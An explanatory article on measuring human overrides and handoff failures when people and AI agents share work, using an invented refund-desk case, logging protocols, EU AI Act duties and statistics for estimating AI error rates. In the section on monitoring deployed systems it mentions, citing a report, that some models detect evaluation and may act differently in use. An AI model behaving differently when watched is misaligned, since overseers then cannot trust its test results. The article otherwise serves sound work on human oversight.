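# Human Overrides and Handoff Failures as Measures of Human-AI Collaboration at Work

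## What counts as an override or a handoff failure?

Human overrides and handoff failures are events that organisations can count when people and AI systems share a job. In an override, a person overrules the AI, for example when a doctor dismisses a drug warning, a programmer rejects a coding tool's change, or a safety driver takes the wheel of a self-driving car. In a handoff failure, work that should pass between the AI and a person stalls, or arrives with errors or gaps. For instance, a customer explains a problem to a chatbot and then has to explain it again to the employee who takes over. Such events occur in hospitals, courts, child welfare agencies, shops and software firms. Managers study them to learn how reliable the AI is and how well people check it, and sometimes to redesign the work.

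A single refund case can include both overrides and handoffs. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI for recording work that people and AI agents do together, describes one such case. A supervisor assigns a refund to an AI agent, meaning software that plans steps and carries them out with tools such as databases and payment systems. The agent looks up the order history, drafts a reply and proposes a discretionary credit. The credit exceeds a policy limit, so the agent requests a human review. A reviewer rewords the reply, changes the amount and records the reason as a goodwill adjustment. The new amount exceeds another limit, so a second reviewer is brought in. Once the credit is approved, a different agent pays it out.

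### The basic terms

An override happens when a person rejects, replaces, reverses or stops an AI output or action that would otherwise have stood. For example, the agent at the refund desk proposes a credit of $40 and the reviewer changes it to $60. The person must also have had a real chance to intervene. If the software pays a credit overnight while nobody is looking, the absence of an override does not show that anyone agreed with the payment.

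A handoff passes a task, with its information and responsibility, from an AI to a person or from a person to an AI. When the reviewer approves the $60 and leaves the payment to an agent, the task goes from person to AI. An escalation is a handoff from AI to person triggered by the AI, a monitoring rule, the customer or a supervisor. In the case above, the credit limit triggers the escalation. A customer can also trigger one by typing "let me talk to a human". A question alone is not a handoff, because the task stays with the agent. In an example from Shahid and colleagues, an agent in the middle of a task asks an employee which of two open orders a customer wants to cancel, and gives the employee a few fixed options and a deadline.

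A handoff failure is a handoff that comes too late, loses needed information, reaches nobody able to act, or does not restore control. All of these are easy to picture at the desk:

- The agent argues with a furious customer for twenty messages before it passes the case on.
- The employee receives the words "wants refund" but not the photographs of the broken lamp.
- The case lands at three in the morning with a night worker who has no authority to pay anyone.
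- The employee takes over, and the agent goes on sending the customer automatic replies.

In *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of nursing research, Xie, Liu and He (2026) point out that a hospital monitoring system can detect a change in a patient and still fail to get the information to a clinician who is accountable for acting on it. This is a handoff failure even though the system detected the change.

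Other sources use narrower or wider definitions. Shahid and colleagues count only approvals with changes as overrides and record outright rejections separately. The EU's AI Act covers more. Its text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to decide not to use it, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. Two companies that both publish an "override rate" may therefore have counted different things.

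### Four arrangements of work

Researchers have classified ways of sharing control between people and machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. The levels of driving automation are a well-known later example. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five roles for the user of an AI agent. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over its part at any time. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is blocked or needs a sign-off. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

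Those roles differ in how much the agent involves its user. For counting overrides, it is more useful to distinguish four arrangements by what a person can do to a particular output and when.

| Arrangement | At the refund desk | What an override looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The AI advises and a person decides | A side panel suggests "refund in full"; the employee makes the decision | The employee decides something else, often without any click that marks the disagreement |
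| The AI proposes an action and a person approves it | A credit waits behind an "approve" button | The reviewer rejects the credit or approves a different one |
| The AI acts while a person watches | The agent answers chats and pays small credits; a supervisor follows on a screen | The supervisor stops the agent, takes over the chat or recalls a payment |
| The AI handles a case until it passes it on | The agent works alone until a limit or the customer brings in an employee | The employee undoes something the agent decided, or a supervisor pulls out a case that the agent would have kept |

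Hospital warnings mostly fit the advisory arrangement, and the doctor overrides one by going ahead with the prescription. Self-driving cars on test belong with the systems that act while a person watches. Companies that test them report disengagements, in which the safety driver or the system itself switches off self-driving during a test. Only the driver's intervention can be an override. When the system switches itself off, the event is an escalation, and the main question is whether the driver was ready to take over.

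When the AI acts and a person watches, an inattentive supervisor lets everything through. When the AI needs approval, inattention should hold everything up, but in practice the supervisor may click "approve" anyway. Feng and colleagues raise this danger of "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for designers, because people who have disengaged from the work take less care over what they approve.

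People also move between arrangements without anyone deciding that they should. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a February 2026 study by Anthropic of people using its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so more often, but they also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A team that shifted in this way from approving steps to watching the agent would see fewer rejected proposals and more interruptions, even if the quality of the agent stayed the same.

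An agent's override count could also differ considerably between stages of its rollout. Shahid and colleagues describe a staged rollout in which a new agent starts in "shadow" mode, where the software records its output but never delivers it. A reviewer who disagrees with a shadow output has not overridden anything, because the output was never going to be used. In "trial" mode people review every result, and in "production" company policy determines which results they see.

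### Events that resemble overrides

Some events that look like overrides in a log mean something else, most commonly edits for style. In a sample record from Shahid and colleagues, a reviewer replaces a paragraph with a warmer one because the tone was too procedural for a customer of eight years who had suffered repeated failures. Under their protocol, this counts as an override, but an optional flag separates refining the agent's decision from substituting another. They argue that the two need different fixes. Frequent refinements suggest that the agent makes the right decision but expresses it badly, while frequent substitutions suggest that it makes the wrong decision.

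The distinction is sound, but reviewers will not always agree on how to apply it. In the same sample record, the reviewer also tells the customer about a request for a goodwill credit, yet the flag still marks the original decision as preserved. Many managers would call an offer of money a new decision. And when the wording is the product, as with advertising copy, a style edit may correct a real fault.

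A change of mind about the task is easier to separate, at least in principle. If the customer finds the missing parcel, the supervisor cancels the refund, even though the agent's draft may have been perfect. Routine precautionary stops also don't reflect a judgement of the AI's work, such as when a manager pauses all payments during maintenance, or a test driver switches to manual control before a stretch of road that the test plan excludes. The CHAP draft has separate commands for pausing, cancelling and superseding work, which keep these events out of the override count if people use them as intended.

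A reversal on appeal is not an override if the reviewer let the output stand. Suppose an agent refuses a refund, a reviewer lets the refusal stand, and a manager grants the refund a month later after the customer complains. The reversal is evidence about the refusal, and possibly about a reviewer who missed a mistake. But the manager may also have seen a receipt that neither the agent nor the reviewer had.

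### Automation bias, alert fatigue and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 article on algorithms in hiring, repeats the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automation failed to detect it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong automated instruction.

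*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, measured how software that warns about unsafe prescriptions affected prescribing errors. The software cut participants' errors by 58.8% when it was correct and raised them by 86.6% when it was incorrect. When it failed to warn of an error, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition without the software. Counting overrides would not capture these missed errors, because there was no warning to override.

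Under the AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system are supposed to remain aware of automation bias, which the European Commission's text defines as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Awareness may not be enough to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the law's focus on the companies that provide AI systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An "approve" button already under the cursor, or a quota of sixty cases an hour, would push a reviewer toward accepting the output even if the reviewer understood the bias well.

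Alert fatigue occurs when people receive so many warnings, or so many useless ones, that they stop giving each one proper attention. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, a 2017 study, describes one explanation, cognitive overload, in which people receive too much information in too little time. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, links alert fatigue to more frequent overrides and a shift from deliberate judgement to quick habit. In hospital interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, published in February 2026, clinicians typically reported dismissing alerts that popped up as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. However, some participants felt less fatigue from alerts that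 were no use to them, because they had stopped relying on them.

Clinicians can have legitimate reasons to dismiss an alert, so an override isn't always a sign of fatigue. Xie and colleagues list several: the message was a duplicate, the clinician already knew of the exception, the alert came at the wrong point in the work, or the clinical decision was justified.

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure it. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Reliance differs from trust, which is an attitude. An employee may distrust a system but have to use it, or like a system and still check it closely. Raees and Papangelis also observe that someone who accepts everything from a very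 accurate system will get good results without relying on it appropriately, because they are merely complying.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI teammates, and the researchers knew each person's initial guess, the AI answers and the correct answer. They could therefore measure reliance by distinguishing good switches, where someone dropped a wrong guess for a correct AI answer, from bad ones, where someone abandoned a correct guess. Good switches were far more common. Overrides were rare, with only 7.7% of final answers differing from both AI responses, and the teams got 81.7% right, compared with slightly more than a third for people alone. A company running a refund desk usually doesn't know what the employee would have decided alone or what the right refund was, so it can't separate good switches from bad ones this way.

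### Why organisations watch these events

Most testing of AI happens before release, in controlled settings. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, explains why this leaves gaps. The same input can produce different outputs each time, and real users behave in ways that no test anticipated. Some models can detect that they are being evaluated, so they may act differently in use. Benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models, also do not measure what happens once a model is part of a larger workflow.

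Overrides and handoffs occur on real cases with real customers. Recording them takes little extra work, since the reviewer had to make the decision anyway. Shahid and colleagues call this human judgement the most valuable signal in the system, and complain that it usually disappears into chat threads and ticket comments. With a good record, an auditor can see what changed, developers can learn from the corrected output, or a company can discover that its policy is unclear. Interest in the subject seems to be ahead of the research. The interaction between people and systems took up a larger share of the discussion at NIST's 2025 workshops than it did of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that it is relatively underexplored.

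### Two readings of the same event

Suppose the refund desk logs 50 overrides in a week. One manager counts them as AI failures and wants fewer, while another thinks the reviewers are doing their job by catching mistakes before they reach customers, and would worry if the number fell.

Medicine has had a version of this argument for years. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Altitude, says the dominant interpretation treats overrides of clinical software as system failures to be minimised. It calls this view "exactly wrong" and argues that an override is expert information about what the patient needed. The paper leaves testing its predictions for later.

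They imagine three clinicians who receive the same correct recommendation to start a heart-failure patient on a particular drug. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training agrees with the evidence but has never started the drug alone, so they override the recommendation and refer the patient to a cardiologist. That override isn't evidence against the recommendation. A third clinician, also early in their career, accepts, but they accept 95% of all recommendations, so their acceptance is hardly evidence for this one. If 35 of 50 doctors overrode the advice because they were unsure of their own skill, software that learned to treat every override as a sign of bad advice would stop recommending a good treatment.

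Both managers at the refund desk assume that the reviewers were right, and the reviewers may have been. To check, someone would need two numbers that the override count doesn't include: how many of the 50 credits were wrong, and how many other wrong credits went through unchallenged that week.

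## What must be recorded for these events to be counted?

A log that holds only the 50 overrides is not enough to calculate either number. The refund desk needs a record of every credit the agent proposed, including those that reviewers approved and those that nobody opened. Each record needs enough detail for someone else to judge the credit later.

### The override record

The table shows such a record for an invented case. A lamp arrived broken, the agent proposed a $40 credit, and a reviewer changed it to $60.

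| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Case and task type | Case 4471; damaged item, discretionary credit | Keeps easy and hard work apart |
| AI and prompt version | Refund agent 3.2; prompt of 14 September | Links a change in the rate to a change in the agent |
| AI output as shown | Credit of $40 and a draft reply | Preserves what the reviewer was judging |
| What the person saw | Draft, order history, photographs of the lamp | Lets an auditor judge from the same evidence |
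| Time on screen | 3 minutes 10 seconds | Exposes approvals too fast to involve reading |
| Action taken | Changed the amount, kept the wording | Separates a new decision from a style edit |
| Who or what started it | Reviewer 12, after the agent asked for a review | Separates requested checks from spontaneous ones |
| Reason code | Goodwill adjustment | Allows counting |
| Free text | "Third breakage this year. $40 won't replace the lamp." | Explains the code |
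| Final decision | $60, with a second reviewer's approval | Shows what the customer received |
| Later outcome | No further contact in 30 days; no audit yet | Helps to show who was right |

The AI's original output is easy to lose, because some systems save only the final text. Shahid and colleagues imagine a founder whose support bot misquotes the refund policy to a customer, who then disputes the charge. The founder still has the customer's email and the final reply, but the bot's draft is in a supplier's logs, which are kept for only thirty days. With a full record, the founder finds seven other tickets in which the same version of the bot quoted the same wrong policy.

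The log must also record the version of the prompt, meaning the standing instructions given to the AI. In another of their examples, a marketing team adjusts its agent's prompt every Friday. Without the prompt version, the team couldn't tell whether a drop in overrides the following week came from the new prompt or from an easier batch of work.

Time on screen is a weak measure of attention, because someone could spend three minutes reading or getting coffee. But two seconds is too short to read a reply and check an order, so a very short time can rule out a proper check.

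The later outcome is the hardest field to fill because it arrives weeks afterwards, usually in a different system, and someone has to match it to the original record by case number. Even then, it may not show whether the decision was right. The customer in case 4471 did not complain again, but they might have been just as content with $40. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a guide to logging under the EU's AI Act, recommends storing the expected output alongside the actual one. That works for a tax calculation, but a discretionary credit may have no expected output until an independent reviewer looks at the same evidence and decides what the credit should have been.

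### The handoff record

The agent had to pass the case on before the reviewer could change the credit. Suppose the agent may pay up to $25 by itself and a single reviewer may approve up to $50.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and direction | Case 4471; refund agent to reviewer |
| Trigger | Proposed credit above the agent's $25 limit |
| Time of request | 14:02 |
| Time of acceptance | 14:19 |
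| Receiver | Reviewer 12, who may approve up to $50 |
| Information passed | Order history, draft reply, summary of the chat |
| Did the receiver have to ask again? | Yes, the customer had to resend the photographs |
| Who had control afterwards | Reviewer 12; the agent stopped sending messages |

The handoff record shows that there was a 17-minute wait and that the customer had to send the same photographs twice. With the override record alone, this case would look fine, since the reviewer saw the photographs and made a decision. The handoff record also shows that a second approval was needed because $60 was more than Reviewer 12 could authorise. That approval needs its own handoff record.

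If a request has no acceptance time, the case may have reached nobody. But the request and acceptance times don't show whether the agent asked too late. If an agent argues with an angry customer for twenty messages and then finds a reviewer within a minute, the handoff will look prompt unless the log also contains the time of the first complaint. A list of attachments shows what information arrived but not what was missing, so the record also includes repeat questions. Experiments on lost information can compare what each side knew, but this is rarely possible at a working refund desk.

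Records should describe the trigger in more detail when software checks the AI's work. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a system that writes medication instructions for patients, including people with cognitive disabilities. Automatic checks send a text to a person if, for example, it is too hard to read or contradicts the prescribed dose. The log records which check flagged the text, which part it flagged and which kind of specialist must resolve the problem. A manager could use this log to spot a check that causes most of the escalations but rarely finds a real fault. The paper reports no user study, so it's unclear how well the design works with real reviewers.

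### What to divide by

An override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of AI outputs that a person had a real chance to override. The second number is usually harder to get. Suppose the refund agent proposed 1,000 credits in the week of the 50 overrides. It paid 400 small ones without human review. The other 600 went into a review queue, where 100 reached a time limit and were paid before anyone opened them. Reviewers opened the remaining 500. In 30 of these, they clicked "approve" and then changed the amount in the payment system, which left no trace in the agent's log.

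| Calculation | Override rate |
|---|---|
| 50 logged overrides out of 1,000 proposals | 5% |
| 50 logged overrides out of 600 in the queue | 8.3% |
| 50 logged overrides out of 500 opened | 10% |
| 80 overrides, including the later changes, out of 500 opened | 16% |

The agent and the reviewers did the same work in every row. The last figure comes closest to the definition, but it still includes every opened credit, whether or not the reviewer had a real chance to override it. It seems better to keep approvals that took under two seconds in the count and report their number separately, because dropping them would raise the rate and hide approvals that suggest inattention.

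An employee who has given up on the agent may refund a customer directly and leave its proposal unopened. This isn't quite an override, because the employee never saw the proposal. But a desk with many such cases has a problem that won't show up in its override rate. The desk could find both these cases and the 30 later changes by matching its payments against the agent's proposals at the end of each week.

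The company also has to decide what counts as one output. Case 4471 contained a reply and an amount of money. If a reviewer changes both, a log organised by case will show one override, while a log organised by decision will show two. Either works as long as the company counts overrides and total outputs in the same unit.

### A protocol for logging these events

The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP), the draft standard that the refund case in the previous section came from, is an attempt to give all these events a common written form. People and agents send messages through a coordinator, a program that checks whether the sender has the authority to take the requested action. The coordinator then adds each accepted message to a log that allows new entries but no changes to existing ones. In stricter set-ups, each entry also contains a hash, a short code computed from the contents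 of the previous entry. If someone later alters an entry, its contents no longer match the hash stored in the next one.

A reviewer can approve, reject, override, abstain or escalate. Agents can also abstain, giving a category such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or lack of authority, which distinguishes a considered refusal from a crash or a timeout. A question has a default answer that applies if nobody replies by the deadline. A handoff lists the tasks with their status, next step and obstacles. In a sample handoff between two shifts of a support team, the note includes a warning to the incoming shift not to approve one reply because the agent quoted yesterday's shipping policy.

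Shahid and colleagues present the refund case in fifteen entries, as an auditor might replay it. The entries include a question from the agent about whether the customer should get a refund or a replacement, a single override that covers both the tone and the credit, and two coworkers' votes to authorise the larger amount.

An override entry records the original output, the exact changes, the result, the reviewer, the reason and the time. That covers much of the record for case 4471, but not the time on screen or the later outcome. Shahid and colleagues state that the protocol cannot protect against a person approving something without reading it.

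CHAP is more helpful with the denominator because it can log how closely each output should be checked. In a sample policy, a person fully reviews all high-stakes work and any output in which the agent reports confidence below 0.70. Other outputs with confidence from 0.70 to 0.85 get a spot check, and the rest get occasional sampling or none. If the log contains these decisions, an analyst can tell an output that a person approved from one that nobody was supposed to check.

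Logging is most reliable when the work cannot continue without it. The PyPI page for *chap-ag2*, a package that connects CHAP to a framework for building agents, gives the example of an agent that proposes a money transfer, which then waits for a person's decision. If the person approves, the transfer runs as proposed, and if they change the amount, it runs with the new amount. If they reject it or abstain, it doesn't run. The reviewer can't skip the record because the decision that releases the money is also the log entry, but a colleague could still make the same payment by another route.

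There is no public sign that anyone has deployed CHAP in real work. The June 2026 paper illustrates it with invented cases and says that it still needs pilots and comparative studies. Brightbeam AI released the specification and code that month, free for anyone to use, according to AI-on-Demand Platform's *Brightbeam AI open-sources CHAP* (2026). PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists packages that connect CHAP to several agent frameworks and one for analysing the logs. In October, Shahid was still calling CHAP "an open proposal" in Agentic AI Foundation's *Notation for the Human-Agent Symphony*. The protocol therefore shows that software can record these events in one format, but it is not yet known whether busy reviewers would fill in the records carefully.

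### Asking for reasons

A reason code is quick to enter and easy to count, and hospitals commonly ask for one when a doctor dismisses a drug alert. But a list of codes can only cover reasons that somebody thought of beforehand. Free text can describe anything, but someone has to read it, and a tired reviewer may type just "ok" or a full stop.

A category and a written reason are more useful together. In one of Shahid and colleagues' examples, a programmer logs every disagreement with a tool that reviews code. After two months, the log contains 31 overrides marked "false positive" (false alarms). That count suggests that the tool flags too much, but not how to fix it. The written reasons point to a cause, since 22 of the 31 overrides involve the same pattern, in which the tool flags an unused parameter that the programmer's framework requires. The programmer can now describe this pattern in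 the tool's prompt.

A code still records only the reviewer's opinion. In another example, a company's security team asks whether engineers have ever dismissed a warning about a real security flaw. The suggested solution is to count the dismissals by reason, which gives the team a list to recheck. The team needs the recheck to answer its question, because an engineer who wrongly dismisses a real flaw will probably also choose "false positive" as the reason.

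In most of these examples, reviewers must give a reason only when they disagree with the AI, which makes approving easier. If changing the $40 credit requires entering a code and a sentence while approving it takes one click, some reviewers will approve credits they would otherwise have changed, especially near the end of a shift. The override rate would then fall even though the agent had not improved.

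Asking for a reason with every approval removes this difference and also produces evidence about the unchallenged cases. Two of the CHAP examples do this where an outside authority may later ask questions. A content moderator who approves the removal of a post cites the rule it broke, and a pharmaceutical expert who releases a batch of medicine explains why a drop in air pressure did not affect it. At a desk that approves hundreds of small credits a day, the same requirement would mostly produce copied phrases. Shahid and colleagues worry that structured reviews could overburden people and encourage mechanical approval. A reasonable compromise would be to require a one-click reason code for every decision, and a written sentence for large credits and a random share of the rest. The company could test the effect by introducing the requirement for half of its reviewers first.

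### What EU law requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act bear on these records, and all three concern high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 gives overseers the power to override an output, and the appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight* lists manual editing as an example.

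The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A night worker who receives escalated cases but has no authority to decide them would not fit that description. The organisations must also keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

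A company could give its overseers an override button, as Article 14 requires, without counting how often they press it. A reason that a reviewer types into a separate ticketing system may not count as part of the logs that the AI system generates automatically. A company that wants to calculate an override rate will probably have to record more than the law requires.

The duties also do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the date as 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the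 extension covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, which contains all three articles. An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

### Records of the reviewers

An override log also records how employees work. The records for case 4471 show how long Reviewer 12 took to accept the case, how long they looked at it, and that they paid more than the agent advised. Over a year, such records would form a detailed account of how quickly and how generously one person decides cases.

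In one of Shahid and colleagues' examples, a junior lawyer approves a liability clause in a contract reviewed with an AI assistant. A partner rewrites the clause and tags the change as the junior's failure to escalate. The paper presents the quarterly count of that tag as the firm's "most actionable training signal". The junior might reasonably see these records as a disciplinary file. As described, they have no place for the junior to explain, for instance, that nobody had told them about the client's special terms.

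Article 26 offers some protection by requiring employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. If the refund company used an AI system to score reviewers from its override log, that system could be high-risk as AI used in employment, even though the refund agent is not. But the duty to inform workers does not let them veto the system, and it would not cover a manager who sorts the log by name in a spreadsheet.

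Other safeguards apply to the log itself. The appliedAI Institute advises organisations to define who can access the logs and under what conditions. Shahid and colleagues recommend keeping sensitive material out of the permanent log. The company would encrypt this material and store it elsewhere, with limits on access and storage time, and the log would contain only a reference and a hash. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because EU data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased, and nobody can erase data from a log that can't be changed. If the company deleted the stored reply to the lamp customer, the log would still contain the reviewer's identity and the time of every decision.

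The company could go further by replacing names with codes, holding the key outside the reviewers' chain of command, and deleting the screen times after an audit. But removing identities altogether would make the records much less useful. If 35 of the week's 50 overrides came from one reviewer, the desk would need to know that before it changed the agent.

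## What can an override rate say about the AI's reliability?

Suppose the refund desk improves its records and staffing so that a reviewer properly reads every credit the agent proposes. In one week, the agent proposes 1,000 credits and reviewers override 50 of them. The override rate is 5%, with a clear denominator. The agent's error rate could still be higher or lower than 5%, because reviewers may have overridden some correct credits and approved some wrong ones.

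The override rate depends on three quantities. The AI's error rate, q, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, h, is the share of wrong outputs that people override, and the false-override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that people override. Wrong outputs therefore contribute qh to the override rate. Correct outputs make up the remaining 1 − q, and contribute (1 − q)f. Adding the two gives:

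override rate = qh + (1 − q)f

Customers are affected by the errors that remain after review. If every justified override repairs the case and every false one spoils it, these are the wrong outputs that people missed plus the correct ones that they spoiled:

final error rate = q(1 − h) + (1 − q)f

The manager knows only the override rate, and one number cannot fix three unknowns. Many different combinations of q, h and f produce 5%.

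### Two desks with the same override rate

The table compares two invented desks that each handle 1,000 credits.

| | Desk A | Desk B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong credits proposed by the agent | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong credits overridden | 40 | 30 |
| Correct credits overridden | 10 | 20 |
| **Override rate** | **5%** | **5%** |
| Catch rate | 80% | 15% |
| False-override rate | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Override precision | 80% | 60% |
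| Wrong credits after review | 20 | 190 |
| **Final error rate** | **2%** | **19%** |

Reviewers cut wrong credits from 50 to 20 at Desk A, but only from 200 to 190 at Desk B, where the company would get almost the same results without them.

Checking the overrides would not reveal this. If an expert rechecked all 50 at each desk, they would find 40 justified at Desk A and 30 at Desk B. Desk B would look somewhat worse, but the expert would not see the 170 wrong credits that its reviewers approved. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what a partial check can establish if nothing is known about the unchecked cases. It puts the agent's error rate between 4% and 99% at Desk A and between 3% and 98% at Desk B.

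Override precision does show whether the overrides help. Under the assumptions above, each justified override removes an error and each false one adds one, so overriding reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are justified. Half is the right threshold only when the errors are about equally serious; a hospital, for example, might accept many false overrides to prevent one fatal dose.

### Auditing the accepted cases

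The most direct way to estimate the missed errors is to have an auditor recheck a random sample of the accepted credits. In a sample of 200 from the 950 accepted credits, the auditor should expect about 2 errors at Desk A and 36 at Desk B. Scaling these up gives about 10 missed errors at Desk A and 171 at Desk B. With these figures and the rechecked overrides, the manager can estimate all three unknowns.

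The audit requires 200 extra judgements, and it is less informative where errors are rare. At Desk A, roughly one audit in ten would find no errors. An auditor who found 2 errors there could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the catch rate was between about 54% and 97%. At Desk B, an auditor who found 36 errors could place it between about 12% and 20%. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) proves a related result about calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The fewer errors a model makes, the more checked cases an auditor needs to verify its calibration.

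Dividing cases into groups and sampling from each can make an audit more precise. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on multiple-choice questions, grouping its answers by its stated confidence. With 200 checked answers, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when they took equal numbers from every group. The method did not require the model's stated confidence to be accurate. A refund desk could similarly group credits by amount. If it checked a larger share of the large credits, it would have to weight the results by each group's share of all credits.

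A company that wanted a second AI to do the audit would first need human judgements to measure how often that AI accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model with an AI judge on text questions. Even under idealised assumptions, only 6 pairings needed fewer human judgements than a direct human audit, and no pairing did on questions with images.

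Human auditors also make mistakes, and these matter most at a desk where real errors are rare. If the auditor at Desk A marked 2% of correct credits as errors, they would report about 6 errors in the sample instead of 2. Having two people judge each apparent error would help. The auditor also shouldn't see what the agent proposed or what the reviewer decided, since either could sway them.

### Planting known errors

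A desk can measure its catch rate directly by seeding errors among the real credits and counting how many the reviewers override. It can get a result within days, and it can seed enough errors for a usable estimate even if the agent rarely makes any. The next section describes an experiment that planted commands in this way.

However, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people work with AI, recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and scoring false alarms as well. At the refund desk, these statements might be unusually large credits that the policy allows. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models as overseers, also records whether an overseer who rejects a wrong recommendation names the rule it broke, because a generally suspicious overseer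 will reject some errors by accident.

Signal detection theory can separate suspicion from skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies this theory to monitoring. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well people distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant they are to reject anything. The standard formulas use Φ⁻¹, which converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

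d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f)

c = −½[Φ⁻¹(h) + Φ⁻¹(f)]

Desk A has a sensitivity of about 3.1 and a criterion of 0.7, while Desk B has 0.9 and 1.5. Desk B's reviewers are worse at recognising errors and more reluctant to override. Telling them to be stricter would address only the reluctance, and they would catch more wrong credits but also spoil more correct ones. A reviewer who sees only a few seeded errors may catch all or none of them, and the formulas give no finite result at 100% or 0%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses a standard correction that adds half a case to the number caught and one to the total, so someone who catches five errors out of five scores 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

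If seeding gives the manager h and f, they can rearrange the first equation to find the AI's error rate:

q = (override rate − f) ÷ (h − f)

Choi and colleagues use the same equation, written in terms of acceptances, to correct for the mistakes of an AI judge. The result is unreliable when h and f are close together, or when the seeded errors are not as hard to spot as real ones. Suppose Desk B seeds blatant errors, such as a $4,000 credit for a lamp, and its reviewers catch half of them. The formula then gives an AI error rate of about 5% when the true rate is 20%, so Desk B's agent would appear to be as good as Desk A's.

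Seeding also has practical drawbacks. If a reviewer approves a planted credit, someone must remove it before the customer receives it. Reviewers who know about the test may look harder than usual, and those who discover it by accident may resent it. It seems fairest to tell reviewers that the desk plants errors, but not when.

### Waiting for outcomes

Sometimes later events show whether the human or the AI was right. This evidence requires no extra judging, but it arrives late and often covers only some kinds of error. A customer who receives too little may complain, while one who receives too much will probably stay quiet, so an overgenerous agent would look very accurate if it were judged by complaints alone.

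People also see the outcome only for the option they chose, as with the lamp customer who might have been content with $40. The problem is more serious with loans, because when an officer refuses a loan that an AI recommended, there is no repayment record to show whether the refusal was right. For small credits, the company could let the agent's amount stand in a random share of the cases that reviewers wanted to change and compare the results. This would mean accepting some errors that staff had already spotted, which would be hard to justify for medical treatment.

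*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) gives formulas for calculating catch rates ("reject-on-wrong") and false-override rates ("reject-on-correct") from logs. Both require knowing the right answer. If the right answer is late or expensive to get, Lee suggests sampling or using substitutes such as disagreements and escalation rates. Sampling is sound, but disagreement is a poor substitute for error, since Desks A and B had the same amount of disagreement but very different numbers of errors.

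### Recording a judgement before the AI's answer

The desk could ask reviewers to enter an amount before they see the agent's proposal, to find out what they would have decided alone. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies in their review recorded a human decision first.

Two measures of appropriate reliance use this extra information. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define them as follows:

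- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** covers cases in which the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of these cases in which the person switched to the correct answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** covers cases in which the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person kept the correct answer.

Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whom the person relied on. RSR is therefore narrower than the catch rate, which also includes wrong outputs on tasks the person would have got wrong alone.

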